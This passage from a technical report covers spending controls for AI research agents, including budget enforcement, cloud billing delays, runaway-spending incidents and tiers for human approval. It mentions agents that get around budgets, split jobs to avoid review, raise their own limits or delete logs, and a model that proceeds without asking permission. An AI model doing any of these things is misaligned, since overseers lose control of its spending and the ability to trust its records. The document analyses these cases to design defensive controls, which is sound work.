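If the network fails before an agent receives the reply to a job submission, the agent may submit the job again. If both requests reach the scheduler, the team pays twice for the same experiment. The agent's software can prevent this by giving each intended job a unique number and reusing it for retries. When the budget program receives a repeated number, it returns the existing job instead of starting another.

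Budgets can also multiply when an agent hands work to other agents (sub-agents). If the main agent has $500 and tells five sub-agents "you may spend $500", they could spend $2,500 in total even if each follows the instruction exactly. The budget program therefore has to track all five as part of the same project.

One solution is a shared account, where every sub-agent sends its jobs through the same admission check and draws on the same $500. In *RSIGym*, any sub-agents that used the run's single key would share its limit. A shared account makes good use of the money, but one sub-agent can spend it all before the others have started.

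The alternative is to divide the $500 in advance, for example by giving each of five sub-agents $80 and the main agent $100. The program reserves the five sub-agent allowances from the parent budget and returns whatever is left unspent. No sub-agent can then spend another's allowance, but one may run out while another has money to spare. The main agent could ask to move money between allowances, and the program would have to check these transfers as strictly as it checks jobs. The early version of *Concordat* that accepted negative transfers shows how an error in this check can create money that was never in the budget.

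Lu and colleagues divide the compute budget by stage. Several agents work on a paper one after another, and each stage has its own limit on GPU-hours, which is low for routine checks and higher for stages that need many experiments. An early agent therefore can't use up the compute that a later one needs to check its work.

Slurm supports either arrangement, because its accounts form a tree in which a limit on one account also applies to every account beneath it. A team could give the project one account with a fixed total and, if it wants separate allowances, create an account under it for each sub-agent. The agents must not be able to create accounts or change the limits.

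### Saving work before a forced stop

A forced stop can waste most of the money already spent on a job. If the illustrative job stops after five of its six hours and has saved nothing, the team has paid $120 and has to start again. Training programs avoid this by saving a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training from that point.

Regular checkpoints limit the loss to the work done since the last one. If the job saves its progress every 30 minutes, a stop means repeating at most half an hour of training, costing up to $12. Saving more often reduces that loss but takes more time and storage.

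Slurm can signal a job a set time before its limit so that the training program can save one more checkpoint. When the job reaches the limit, Slurm signals the program to end and, by default, kills it 30 seconds later. Kubernetes also waits 30 seconds by default before killing a program it has told to stop.

That may be too short for a large model. With a common training method, a model of 7 billion parameters needs a checkpoint of roughly 100 gigabytes, which takes about 100 seconds to write at one gigabyte per second. The software therefore has to send the warning earlier, and the reservation has to include the time for saving. If the software sends the warning only when the budget is empty, saving the final checkpoint will exceed the budget.

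A checkpoint saves money only if the next run uses it. When Slurm restarts a job after a machine failure, it runs the job's script from the beginning. The script has to look for a checkpoint and load it, or the training starts over.

The budget should also leave enough to test the trained model. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours of GPU time to train a language model to turn a customer's questions into database queries. In one run, the software that launched GPU jobs applied this limit to the final test as well, so the agent saved its model and skipped one of the planned evaluations. Liu and colleagues recommend stating explicitly what a budget covers. To enforce that, the software has to require each request to specify which budget it draws on, and reserve enough for testing before it lets training use the rest.

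Writing up the results needs very little compute, so a system can allow it after the GPU budget has run out. *RECLAIM* takes away the agent's GPUs and gives it one last turn to report what it ran and measured. The agent can't call any tools during that turn, so it uses only the tokens needed for the report.

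## Cloud cost caps and cases of runaway spending

A team that rents GPUs from a cloud provider may have no budget software of its own and rely on the provider's billing tools. Most of these tools help people track a monthly bill, using cost figures that can be hours or even a day old. An agent that keeps renting machines can spend thousands of dollars before the spending appears in those figures.

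### Why costs appear late

On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, each request to start a server or call a language model shows up within minutes in an activity log called CloudTrail. The cost of that request appears in the billing data about a day later, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. The cost takes longer because the provider first has to collect usage from many services and apply the customer's prices, discounts and credits.

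AWS Budgets compares spending with an amount the customer chooses. AWS updates the spending figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that spending may pass the threshold before the customer gets a notice. A second tool, AWS Cost Anomaly Detection, checks for unusual spending. According to AWS, it can take up to 24 hours to detect a problem, and a new monitor can take 24 hours to start working.

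The previous section's formula for overshoot counted the time between meter readings and the time needed to stop the jobs. With cloud billing, the wait between readings is only part of the delay, so the bound becomes:

overshoot ≤ spending rate × (detection delay + shutdown delay)

The detection delay runs from when spending passes the limit until a person or program that can act detects it. It includes the wait for cost data, for the next check and, if the only control is an email, for someone to read it. The shutdown delay runs from then until the machines stop costing money. The spending rate has to be the highest rate reached at any point in the two delays, because an agent may keep adding machines.

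The illustrative job from earlier, with eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, costs $24 an hour. A 12-hour delay would let it overshoot by $288, and ten such jobs by $2,880. The overshoot grows if the alert email goes unread. *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) gives the example of an alert that arrives at midnight on a Saturday and goes unread until Monday. If nobody reads it for 33 hours, the ten jobs spend another $7,920.

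A team can also use the bound to work out how early a slow control has to act:

action level = limit − spending rate × total delay

Suppose the limit is $1,000 a month and the total delay is 24 hours. If the agent can run only one eight-GPU job at a time, it can spend up to $576 during the delay, so the control has to act when recorded spending reaches $424. If the agent can run ten such jobs at once, it can spend $5,760 during the delay, so no action level is low enough to keep it within the limit. An eight-GPU quota does little to limit total spending on its own, but here it slows spending enough for a delayed control to work. However, the control acts while more than half the budget is still recorded as unspent, so a person then has to check actual spending and decide whether the agent may continue.

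The other remedy is to calculate costs without waiting for the bill. A design published on AWS re:Post, a site for technical advice about AWS, reads the log of language-model calls, prices each one and checks the budget every minute. Rented GPUs are even easier to price, because the team needs only the number of machines, their start times and their hourly rates. If the log is five minutes behind, the check runs every minute and stopping the machines takes another minute, ten illustrative jobs would overshoot the budget by at most $28. The calculation misses some charges, such as storage and data transfer, so the team still needs to compare its total with the bill.

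### Which controls stop work

A basic AWS budget only sends messages. AWS sends each alert about actual spending once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold, so a person who dismisses it won't get it again that period. AWS can also send an alert when it forecasts that spending will pass the budget, but it needs about five weeks of past usage to make a forecast, so a new project can't get these alerts in its first month.

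A budget can also trigger an action, either automatically or after a person approves it. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* explains that the action can apply a policy that forbids the agent to create new resources, or it can target particular servers. The policy alone leaves existing machines running, so ten eight-GPU machines would still cost $240 an hour. Targeting servers can also miss some machines, because the team has to choose the targets beforehand and the agent may have rented others since.

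Stopping a server may also fail to end the spending. Many customers use Auto Scaling, an AWS feature that keeps a chosen number of servers running. If a budget action stops one of those servers, Auto Scaling restarts or replaces it unless a second action removes its permission to do so. All these actions depend on the same delayed cost data as the alerts. An add-on called Budget Controls for AWS also depends on that data. It sends an email at 80% of a budget and acts at 90%. According to AWS, it covers ordinary servers, several database services, and notebooks for writing and testing machine-learning code.

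In September 2026 AWS announced a monthly spend limit that pauses a whole project. According to AWS documentation quoted by Heaton, the pause stops the project's resources. Heaton also lists warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit. At launch, only a limited number of customers could use the feature. A team that has it could run a small job with a $20 limit, then compare the final bill with the limit to see how quickly the pause takes effect.

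Google announced its own spend caps on 28 July 2026. A cap blocks further paid use of a service once costs reach a set amount. Nambi (2026) says in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that the cap acts within minutes for AI services. The block stays in place until a person lifts it, and Google doesn't delete any data. During the public preview, each cap covers one service in one project for a month. An agent that uses three services therefore needs three caps, and could spend up to the sum of all three.

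The preview supports four services: the Gemini API (for access to Google's language models), Agent Platform, and Cloud Run and Cloud Run Functions (which run customers' programs). It doesn't support Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, including those with GPUs. A cap could therefore cut off an agent's calls to Gemini while its training machines kept incurring charges. After the cap takes effect, customers also still pay fixed fees for capacity they have committed to buy.

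An ordinary budget on Microsoft Azure only sends notifications. Cost data typically takes 8 to 24 hours to appear, and Azure compares it with budgets once a day. A team can connect the notification to a script that shuts machines down, but the script is subject to the same delays. Azure also offers a spending limit that disables the customer's services once a credit runs out. This limit is available for free trials and other accounts that include credit, but not for ordinary pay-as-you-go accounts.

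| Control | What it does at the limit | Would it stop a rented GPU machine? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets alert | Sends a message | No |
| AWS budget action | Blocks new resources or acts on chosen servers | Only if the team chose that machine beforehand |
| AWS project spend limit | Pauses the project | It should, for customers who have the feature |
| Google spend cap | Blocks one service in one project | Not on Compute Engine |
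| Azure budget | Sends a notification | Only if the team adds a shutdown script |
| Azure spending limit | Disables services | Yes, but only on accounts that include credit |

In December 2026, AWS added a faster spending control for language models, Amazon Bedrock Gateway. It gives each user, group or application a dollar budget and checks that budget before a request reaches the model (Goldstuck, *AWS re:Invent*). Research systems use a similar check before admitting jobs. The gateway covers only model calls made through Bedrock, AWS's language-model service, so a team needs a separate limit for the machines its agent rents.

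Some AWS controls don't depend on cost, so AWS can apply them when a request arrives instead of waiting for billing data. In a post for Waxell, which sells controls for AI agents, Kelly points to two. A service control policy limits what anyone in an account may do, and can forbid certain types of server. A service quota limits how many resources the account may use.

These controls need some adjustment for machine-learning research, because banning every expensive server would prevent an agent from renting GPUs. A team could instead allow one type of GPU machine and set a low quota for it. The team would still need a budget, since neither control tracks what the project has spent.

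In its guidance on agents, AWS also suggests slowing an agent as it approaches a limit, before cutting it off. A slower agent spends less during any remaining delay. For GPU jobs, the equivalent is to allow fewer machines at once as the budget runs down.

Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that paid services should come with a hard cap unless the customer removes it. He acknowledges that a business may not want its application to fail when its budget runs out, but thinks most customers would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. This is less of a problem for experiments, since a training run that saves checkpoints can resume later. But if experiments share an account with a public website, a cap on the whole account could take the website down too. Giving the agent a separate account avoids that problem.

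### The DN42 network scan

The most detailed public case of an agent overspending on a cloud account took place in May 2026 on DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the routing methods used on the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) is the main source, published days later by Lan Tian, an operator on the network.

On 9 May an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site where DN42 members register. It introduced itself as an AI agent whose user wanted it to join the network and index it. It asked an administrator to do the registration because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. It also had a deadline, since the AWS key its user had given it would expire the following week.

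Members closed the request and told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission. The agent later submitted a registration of its own. Some members were uneasy because making an index would involve scanning, or sending messages to many addresses to find out which machines and services respond.

The agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case a machine failed. InfoQ reports that the agent chose five AWS servers with 48 virtual processors each, load balancers to spread traffic across machines, and Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand. People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

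DN42 members then set out to waste the agent's tokens and its owner's money. They asked it to calculate how long it would take to scan a block of about 10^36 addresses, and to set up an opt-out procedure. One member directed it to a fake blog full of junk text written to trap AI programs. Lan Tian also describes efforts to run up its charges for data leaving AWS. Strangers who can send messages to an agent can therefore run up its owner's bill, even if they never obtain its keys.

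After about 24 hours, the operator stopped the agent and wrote that it had cost too much and that several charges had appeared on the card. About an hour later, an email to the DN42 mailing list gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894.

The operator blamed repeated use of a CloudFormation template, a file that tells AWS which machines and services to create. Each time the agent applied the template, AWS created another set. The size of the bill fits that explanation. Five servers with 48 processors each would cost $3.60 an hour at Nebius's rate of $0.015 per processor per hour, while the bill averaged about $272 an hour over 24 hours. AWS charges more than Nebius, but probably not 75 times more, so most of the money must have gone on duplicates, data traffic or other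 services. Without an itemised bill, outsiders cannot tell how much the DN42 members added.

Kelly distinguishes what Lan Tian saw from what the operator reported. Lan Tian and other members dealt with the agent directly, but the reports of the bill, the refund and the duplicated template all come from the operator. The original request is behind a sign-in, and the email doesn't appear in the list's public archive. Lan Tian's account also gives the bill as $6,531.10 in one place. The request for donations gave the operator a reason to exaggerate, and one DN42 member had suspected a scam on the first day because the agent mentioned AWS and a deadline. The case is good evidence of how an agent can multiply cloud resources, but weaker evidence of the exact cost.

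If the bill is accurate, a delayed alert would have helped little. At the bound of $272 an hour, an eight-hour delay would have cost about $2,180, and the entire bill would have accrued within a 24-hour delay. A control that acted within ten minutes would have kept the overshoot to about $45.

These figures assume that the agent spent at a constant rate. If it kept adding servers, it spent faster towards the end. If the rate rose steadily from zero over the 24 hours, it would have reached $544 an hour, and the last eight hours would have cost about $3,630. An eight-hour delay could therefore have cost two-thirds more than it would have at the average rate.

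The operator apparently learned of the problem from the card charges. Kelly points out that there is no public record of whether the operator had set up AWS alerts, so the case doesn't show that an alert failed. A quota would have been more useful than an alert. The five servers had 240 virtual processors in total, so a quota of 240 would have allowed them and refused every duplicate. The key's expiry date limited the agent's time but not its spending. Another week at the average rate would have cost about $46,000.

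The operator later proposed restarting with a more restricted AWS key and a maximum scanning speed of 100 megabits per second. Kelly found no evidence that this happened.

### An accounting agent and a coding agent

An agent that pays for each request can lose money much faster than one that rents servers. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case that Help Net Security had covered, from a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant, Google's security business. An unnamed financial company was using an agent to reconcile discrepancies in its accounts when the agent came across a corrupted empty value and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making over 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour. This ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

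At $50,000 an hour, a one-minute delay costs more than $800. A cloud budget that updates every eight hours can't limit such a loss. Churchill recommends checking a cumulative budget and a maximum call rate before each paid call, and having the agent stop and ask for help when it can't resolve a tool failure. At the average price of $3.33 per call, a limit of 200 calls would have kept the cost to about $670.

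The case has an established source, but many details are missing. The company is anonymous, and Churchill doesn't say which service the agent called or how the company noticed the loop. The figures are also unusual for a language model. At $2.50 per million input tokens, $3.33 would buy 1.3 million tokens, far more than most requests contain. The agent also averaged more than four calls a second, so it probably ran many at once or called some other expensive service. The loop is believable, but the $50,000 figure is hard to check.

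A still larger figure, $78,000, has much weaker support because it is an estimate and comes from a story with no traceable first-hand source. In *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, Cross (2026) says that a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to check part of a user interface. According to the story, Codex created 826 child tasks, switched to a more expensive model and deleted most of its logs, and the user had no spending cap or alert.

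The token counts also raise doubts about that estimate. Cross reports that 104 of the child tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens. Even if those tasks accounted for the entire $78,000 and the other 722 cost nothing, the price would have been only $0.53 per million tokens. Discounts for text that the model had already read could partly explain the low price, or the counters may have counted the same tokens several times. Until better evidence appears, the story shouldn't count as an established case of runaway spending.

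### Stolen keys

Some large bills come from stolen credentials rather than an agent's mistake. InfoQ reports that a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in one day. Attackers had extracted a long-lived access key from one of its servers and used it to call Claude models through Bedrock. The agency used the same key, which it already had, to try out a chatbot that should have cost less than $100.

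The key gave access to all of Bedrock, although the chatbot needed only a small, cheap model. A key restricted to that model would have made the theft much less costly, and a temporary key would have given the attackers less time. The agency learned of the theft from its credit card. The evidence is fairly good because Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, described the case publicly under his own name, although he didn't identify the agency.

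Budget software that checks an agent's requests doesn't limit attackers' spending, because their requests never pass through it. The limit has to apply to the key or the billing account. An experiment-running agent creates the same risk if it stores a powerful cloud key on a machine where it also runs code from the internet.

Google Cloud customers have reported similar losses. AIChief, summarising reports by the technology news site The Register, describes customers who had put Google Maps keys on public web pages, following Google's guidelines. Google later allowed such keys to call its Gemini models, and strangers used the keys. Rod Danan, who runs a company that helps people prepare for job interviews, reported a bill of $10,138 after about 30 minutes. At that rate, even a control that took ten minutes to act would have allowed about $3,400 in charges.

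The developer Isuru Fonseka thought his spending was capped at $250 but was charged about 17,000 Australian dollars. Google had automatically moved his account to a billing tier with a higher spending limit. A team should therefore check whether its provider can raise a limit without asking. These reports come from named customers through an established news outlet, though only Google could confirm how each key leaked.

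### Large bills from ordinary use

A large bill doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone out of control. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending by its employees. Delayed billing data can't explain this overspend, since even monthly reports would have shown the trend in that time. Uber needed to decide how much each employee could use.

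Amazon's own overspending included a failed $1.8 million job that used Claude. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* attributes this to the choice of an expensive model and missing spending controls. At a third of the price, a smaller Claude model would have processed the same number of tokens for about $600,000. Amazon replied that a few isolated examples don't reflect how its teams work. People chose the model and approved the work, so this case is better evidence about planning than about agents acting alone.

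Spending can also be high on purpose. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* covers Peter Steinberger, a developer who runs coding agents on a very large scale. His bill averages about $1,800 an hour, more than six times the DN42 average. A monitoring program that checked only for a high spending rate would flag his agents all month, but would miss a smaller project spending ten times what its owner intended. The program also has to compare each agent's spending with what the team planned for it.

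The distinction also affects what a team should do first. If a thief has the key, the team must revoke it, because stopping the agent won't stop the thief. If the agent is at fault, the team must stop both the agent and its machines, which keep costing money after the agent stops. A team may have nobody watching for either problem. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* quotes a researcher at the security company Forcepoint as saying that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely review how agents work. Forcepoint sells security products, so it has an interest in the warning, but in both the DN42 and the $14,000 cases the first sign of the problem came from the credit card.

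### GPU experiments

These cases involve coding agents, agents for general or business tasks, stolen keys, and people who used more than they had planned. None involves an agent running GPU experiments, and well-documented public cases of such an agent exceeding its GPU budget are hard to find.

Such overspending may be more common than published cases suggest, because companies have little reason to disclose it and an agent on a university cluster produces no credit card bill to reveal it. Most published research projects also set firm limits, and their agents often stayed well below them.

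GPU rental limits how fast an agent can spend money. At $3 per GPU-hour, an agent would need about 91 GPUs to match the average rate in the DN42 case, and nearly 17,000 to match the accounting agent's. Few customers could rent that many at short notice, and providers often give new accounts a small GPU quota or none at all. Losses as fast as the accounting agent's are still possible if the experiments call paid language models, for instance to write training examples or grade answers.

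The more likely problem with GPUs is a machine that nobody turns off. Suppose an agent rents eight H100s, starts a job at 6 p.m. on Friday and crashes, and the job fails immediately. If nobody finds the machine until 9 a.m. on Monday, it will have sat idle for 63 hours and cost $1,512 at the illustrative price of $24 an hour. Spending never rises above that normal rate, so an alert for sudden increases may not trigger.

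A time limit has to shut down the machine as well as the training program, because the machine still costs money after the program ends. A team can set each machine to turn itself off after the longest time its job may take, and have a separate program delete any machine that no current job needs. Both should work without the agent, which may have crashed or lost track of what it rented. On many clouds, the disks attached to a stopped machine still cost money, so the team also has to delete any disks it no longer needs.

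An agent that compares prices may rent from several providers, and a cap at one doesn't count spending at the others. With a $1,000 cap at each of three providers, the agent could spend $3,000. A team that wants to limit its total spending to $1,000 can divide that amount among the three caps, but this may leave money unused at one provider while another runs out. Otherwise, the team needs its own program to add up the cost of every machine at all three.

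## Deciding which jobs need human approval

A hard cap limits how much a team can lose in total, but an agent with $3,000 left can still spend all of it on one badly designed experiment. A person who reviews the job first might prevent that, but their time costs money, and so does the wait. The approval threshold is the job cost above which a human must agree before launch. It should therefore be set at the point where a review starts to save more than it costs.

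### A simple threshold

Suppose that a reviewer would reject a share p of the agent's jobs as waste. Without a review, the expected waste on each job is p × job cost. A review costs the reviewer's time and the delay, even when the answer is yes. It pays when:

p × job cost > reviewer's cost + cost of delay

Dividing both sides by p gives the threshold:

approval threshold = (reviewer's cost + cost of delay) ÷ p

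Twenty minutes of a researcher's time at $150 an hour costs $50. If eight reserved GPUs, which together cost $24 an hour, sit idle for 40 minutes in the meantime, the delay adds $16. With p at 5%, the threshold is $66 ÷ 0.05 = $1,320, or 440 GPU-hours at the illustrative price. The $144 job from earlier is far below that, and reviewing it would cost $66 to save an average of $7.20.

The table shows how the threshold changes with p and with the delay. The last column assumes that the eight GPUs wait ten hours for an answer.

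| Share rejected as waste (p) | No delay cost | $16 of delay | $240 of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $6,600 | $29,000 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $1,320 | $5,800 |
| 20% | $250 | $330 | $1,450 |

A team that answers approval requests quickly can require approval for much smaller jobs than a team that answers the next morning. A team that rents its GPUs only after approval can do the same, because no GPUs sit idle while the request waits.

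The formula assumes that a wasteful job wastes its whole cost, although a job that crashes in the first minute wastes almost nothing. It also ignores useful jobs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. For both reasons, the true threshold is higher than the formula gives. p includes only the wasteful jobs that a reviewer would recognise from the request, so if 10% of jobs are wasteful and the reviewer spots half of them, p is 5%.

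The job cost in the formula is the expected cost. A team would do better to compare the job's highest possible cost with the threshold, as the admission check does, so that a job can't skip review because its cost was underestimated.

### Estimating p

The share of wasteful jobs varies widely between agents. In the AlphaLab campaign where 17 of GPT-5.2's 45 experiments produced no valid measurement, p could have been as high as 38%, which would put the threshold at about $175. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had 1 failure in 37 experiments, the same calculation gives about $2,400. Both thresholds are probably too low, because a reviewer couldn't have foreseen every failure.

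The type of job matters too. In the ten-week project that Safdar and Saadeldin describe, the agent kept 36% of its changes in the first phase and only 12% in the last, when it worked on the largest dataset. A rejected change can still be useful because it rules out an idea. But after its best result in the last phase, the agent tried five narrow variations on the same component, and all five failed. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different design. A reviewer who read those notes could reasonably have refused the fourth or fifth variation.

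A team can estimate p by picking finished jobs at random and asking whether a reviewer would have refused them. This causes no delay, but a small sample can mislead. If 5% of jobs are wasteful, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none. A new project should therefore start with a cautious guess and revise it as the sample grows.

### Four tiers

With a single threshold, smaller jobs start without approval and larger ones wait for it. Adding two levels makes better use of people's time, with a notice for middle-sized jobs and a decision by a senior person for the largest.

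| Highest possible cost | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to $200 | The job starts automatically and appears in a daily summary |
| $200 to $1,320 | The job starts at once, and a named person gets a message and can stop it |
| $1,320 to $10,000 | The job waits for one person's approval |
| Over $10,000 | The job waits for the person who controls the project's whole budget |

The same formula gives the other boundaries. Reading a notice takes perhaps two minutes, which costs $5, and the job keeps running in the meantime. At p = 5%, a notice would be worth sending for jobs that cost $100 or more if it always prevented the whole loss. If half the money is spent before somebody stops the job, the threshold rises to $200.

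For the largest jobs, suppose a senior review costs $500 in time and delay and stops 5% of the jobs that an ordinary reviewer would have passed. The review is then worth its cost for jobs of $10,000 or more. A lower threshold may suit a small project, because a job that takes half the remaining budget rules out other experiments, and an ordinary reviewer may not know what those are.

These amounts apply only to jobs that fit within the quota and the hard cap.

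### What a reviewer needs to see

Twenty minutes is enough only if the request contains the right information. Before every run, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had to write down its reasons, the published work behind the idea, the exact change, and the size of the network. A request for money also needs the highest possible cost, the cheaper tests the agent already tried, and a stopping rule (the result that would end the job early).

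| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether a new way of selecting training data lowers the model's error |
| Expected cost | 8 GPUs for 72 hours, $1,728 |
| Highest cost | 8 GPUs for 96 hours, $2,304 |
| Smaller alternatives tried | Three runs on a tenth of the data, whose results differed too little to separate from chance |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 12 hours if the error is no lower than the old method's at the same point |

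The purpose should state what the team will do differently depending on the result. If the team would do the same thing either way, the job is probably a waste, even if the agent designed it well.

If software outside the agent enforces the stopping rule in this example, a run that goes badly costs $288 instead of $2,304. At p = 5%, the expected waste falls from $115 to about $14, and a full review would cost more than it saves. The reviewer could also approve the job in stages, releasing $288 now and the rest after seeing the 12-hour result. However, a stopping rule catches only the problems it measures, so it may miss a job that trains well but answers a useless question.

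### Many small jobs

At the illustrative price, the longest job in the ten-week project cost $864. With an approval threshold of $1,320 per job, the agent could have run the entire project, about $7,200 of GPU time, without needing approval. A job threshold therefore needs to be paired with a cumulative limit on how much the agent may spend between human reviews.

Reviewing a batch of jobs takes longer than reading one request. An hour-long review costs $150 if the agent keeps working. At p = 5%, the formula gives a cumulative limit of $3,000, assuming the reviewer learns enough to prevent as much waste in the next batch as there was in the last. The ten-week project would have reached that limit twice.

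The cumulative limit also restricts job splitting, where an agent divides one large job into many smaller ones that each start automatically. For example, an agent could run a $6,000 search over training settings as 60 jobs of $100. It may not be trying to avoid review, since such a search naturally consists of separate runs. Under the limit, the first 30 jobs would start and the 31st would wait for approval.

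That still lets $3,000 through, more than twice the job threshold. To close most of this gap, the software can require every job to name the experiment it belongs to, add up the cost of each experiment's jobs, and compare that total with the approval threshold. The 14th job would then wait for approval. An agent that gives each job a different experiment name can avoid this check but not the cumulative limit, which counts all its jobs together.

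Well-documented cases of agents splitting jobs to avoid approval are hard to find. The nearest published case concerns payments. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, paid for a coding agent from an account that automatically added $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. He discovered the cost of a weekend's work when he looked at his phone over dinner. Many of his employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but he has no limit. He had authorized each refill in advance, with no cap on the number of refills.

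A long run of failures is sometimes a better reason for review than high spending. In its first phase, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ran a stretch of 29 experiments, of which only six helped. At the project's median cost of about $7.50 per experiment, a $66 review of any one of them would have cost more than it saved, even if the job was certain to fail. But the agent didn't recognise that it had run out of useful ideas for the kind of change it was trying. After the researchers gave it access to published papers and let it change more of the code, the share of changes it kept rose from 21% to 38%, though the cause is uncertain because they changed several things at once. A team could require a review after, say, ten jobs in a row without an improvement, whatever those jobs cost.

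### A job that grows after approval

An approval should cover a specific version of the code, a number of GPUs, a time limit and a maximum cost. To change any of these, the agent needs to ask again, and the software should compare the new total cost with the threshold. Suppose a $1,200 job starts with only a notice, and the agent then asks for another 20 hours on eight GPUs, which cost $480. The extension alone would need only a notice, but the total of $1,680 is above the $1,320 threshold, so the job should save a checkpoint and wait for a person to approve it.

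An approval should also be valid for only one use. InfoQ reports that in the DN42 case, the agent repeatedly applied the template that created its machines, making another set each time. Someone approving the template might have expected only one set.

A reviewer deciding whether to extend a job should compare the extra cost with what the extra training is likely to show, and ignore the money already spent, which can't be recovered either way. Otherwise an agent can get an expensive job approved through a series of small extensions, each of which seems too small to refuse after so much spending.

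### An agent that changes its own limit

A limit doesn't constrain an agent that can raise it, so the software should refuse any change to a limit that comes from the agent's own account, and a person should approve each increase. Even a small increase deserves more attention than a job of the same cost, because it applies to every later job.

An agent that hands work to a sub-agent has to share its spending authority, just as it shares its budget. The sub-agent's approval threshold should be no higher than the main agent's, and its jobs should count towards the same experiment totals. Otherwise, the main agent could split a large job between several sub-agents to avoid needing approval. Approval must also come from outside this group of agents, since two agents that can approve each other's requests have the same power as one that approves its own.

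Telling an agent to ask before it launches a job isn't enough, because it may not ask. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model would push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. If such a model ran experiments, the software that launches jobs would have to hold them until a human approved them.

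### An urgent job at night

Suppose an agent requests a $2,000 job on eight GPUs at 11 p.m. and the reviewer won't answer until 9 a.m. The right response depends mainly on whether the team is already paying for the GPUs. If it has reserved them, they will cost $240 overnight whether or not anyone uses them. The software can let the job run until morning, save a checkpoint, and stop it unless the reviewer approves the rest. A wasteful job would add nothing to that night's GPU bill, but it would displace any other job that could have used the GPUs.

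If the team would have to rent GPUs for a job, the job should wait for approval, because the delay does little harm. A real deadline may justify waking someone to approve it, which requires having a person on call. The team should also count how often the agent describes a job as urgent. It could give the agent a small overnight allowance that counts toward the cumulative limit.

In either case, silence shouldn't count as approval. OpenAI applies a similar principle to safety alerts during training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company expects staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposed system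 that would alert a person on call and could pause the run automatically.

### Jobs that need approval whatever they cost

The price of a job is a poor guide to the harm it could do. The *RSIGym* agent that got around its budget spent only about $0.06 that way. Training a small open model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests may take only a few GPU-hours, but a $5,000 job may repeat a well-tested training run just to see how much the results vary.

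A team also needs a list of risky actions that require approval whatever they cost. It might include running a very capable model with internet access, executing code from an unknown source, using personal data, or deleting results that other people need. Each job then goes to the approval tier required by its cost or its risk, whichever is higher.

Approval can depend on grounds other than price. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible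 argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls them an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes the same rigour hard to achieve.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process in detail. The team explains how it trains the model to behave as intended, confines it, and monitors it. Another person then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company has to activate a plan to pause every run that depends on that case.

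That last rule would also be useful for ordinary spending. If a reviewer approves ten jobs on the same dataset and the agent finds an error in the data, all ten approvals should lapse.

OpenAI has since applied part of the proposal to smaller work. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which agents generate model output must now be linked to an approved safety case. A central service gives each job an identifier and checks it when the job requests output. Output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop the job. The safety case rule applies to a $5 evaluation as well as a $5 million training run, but senior staff don't have to read a new argument for each job if many similar jobs can share one case.

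Such reviews can cost far more than they save in wasted compute. The illustrative frontier run from earlier uses 20,000 GPUs and costs about $130 million in total. At p = 5%, a review would prevent $6.5 million of waste on average. If the GPUs stood idle, each day of delay would cost $1.44 million, so a five-day delay would cost more than the review saved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs provided evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It paused because of the danger the model might pose, which a formula for wasted money doesn't measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

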